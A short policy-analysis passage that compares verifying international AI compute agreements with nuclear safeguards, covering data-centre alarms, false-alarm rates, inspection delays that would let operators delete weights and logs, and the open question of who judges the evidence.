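When inspectors of civil nuclear plants find an anomaly, such as a broken seal or a gap in the records of nuclear material, they investigate by asking the operator for an explanation and taking more measurements. If they can't resolve the problem, the governments on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency decide whether the state has broken its obligations.

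An alarm at a data centre could work the same way. The verifier might first ask what was running, then check the answer against logs and network records, and inspect the chips only if the explanation didn't match those records. The first steps would have to be quick and routine, because the day-long power test would produce about 36 false alarms a year across 100 honest facilities, too many for an international council to vote on each one.

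Speed also matters because digital evidence is easy to destroy. Under the test-ban treaty, up to nine days can pass between a request and the start of an inspection. The cavity and radioactive rock left by an explosion will still be there, but an AI operator could use that time to stop a training run and delete the weights and logs. An AI agreement would therefore need either much faster access or records that the operator can't erase.

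It is also unclear who would judge the evidence. Seferis and Fist leave suspicious jobs to a regulator, which makes sense within one country. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should trigger a response, who would settle disputes, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. An inspector who finds weights changing on the chips has good evidence of training, but proving that the run exceeded a limit also requires a reliable record of how long it has lasted and how many chips it has used.
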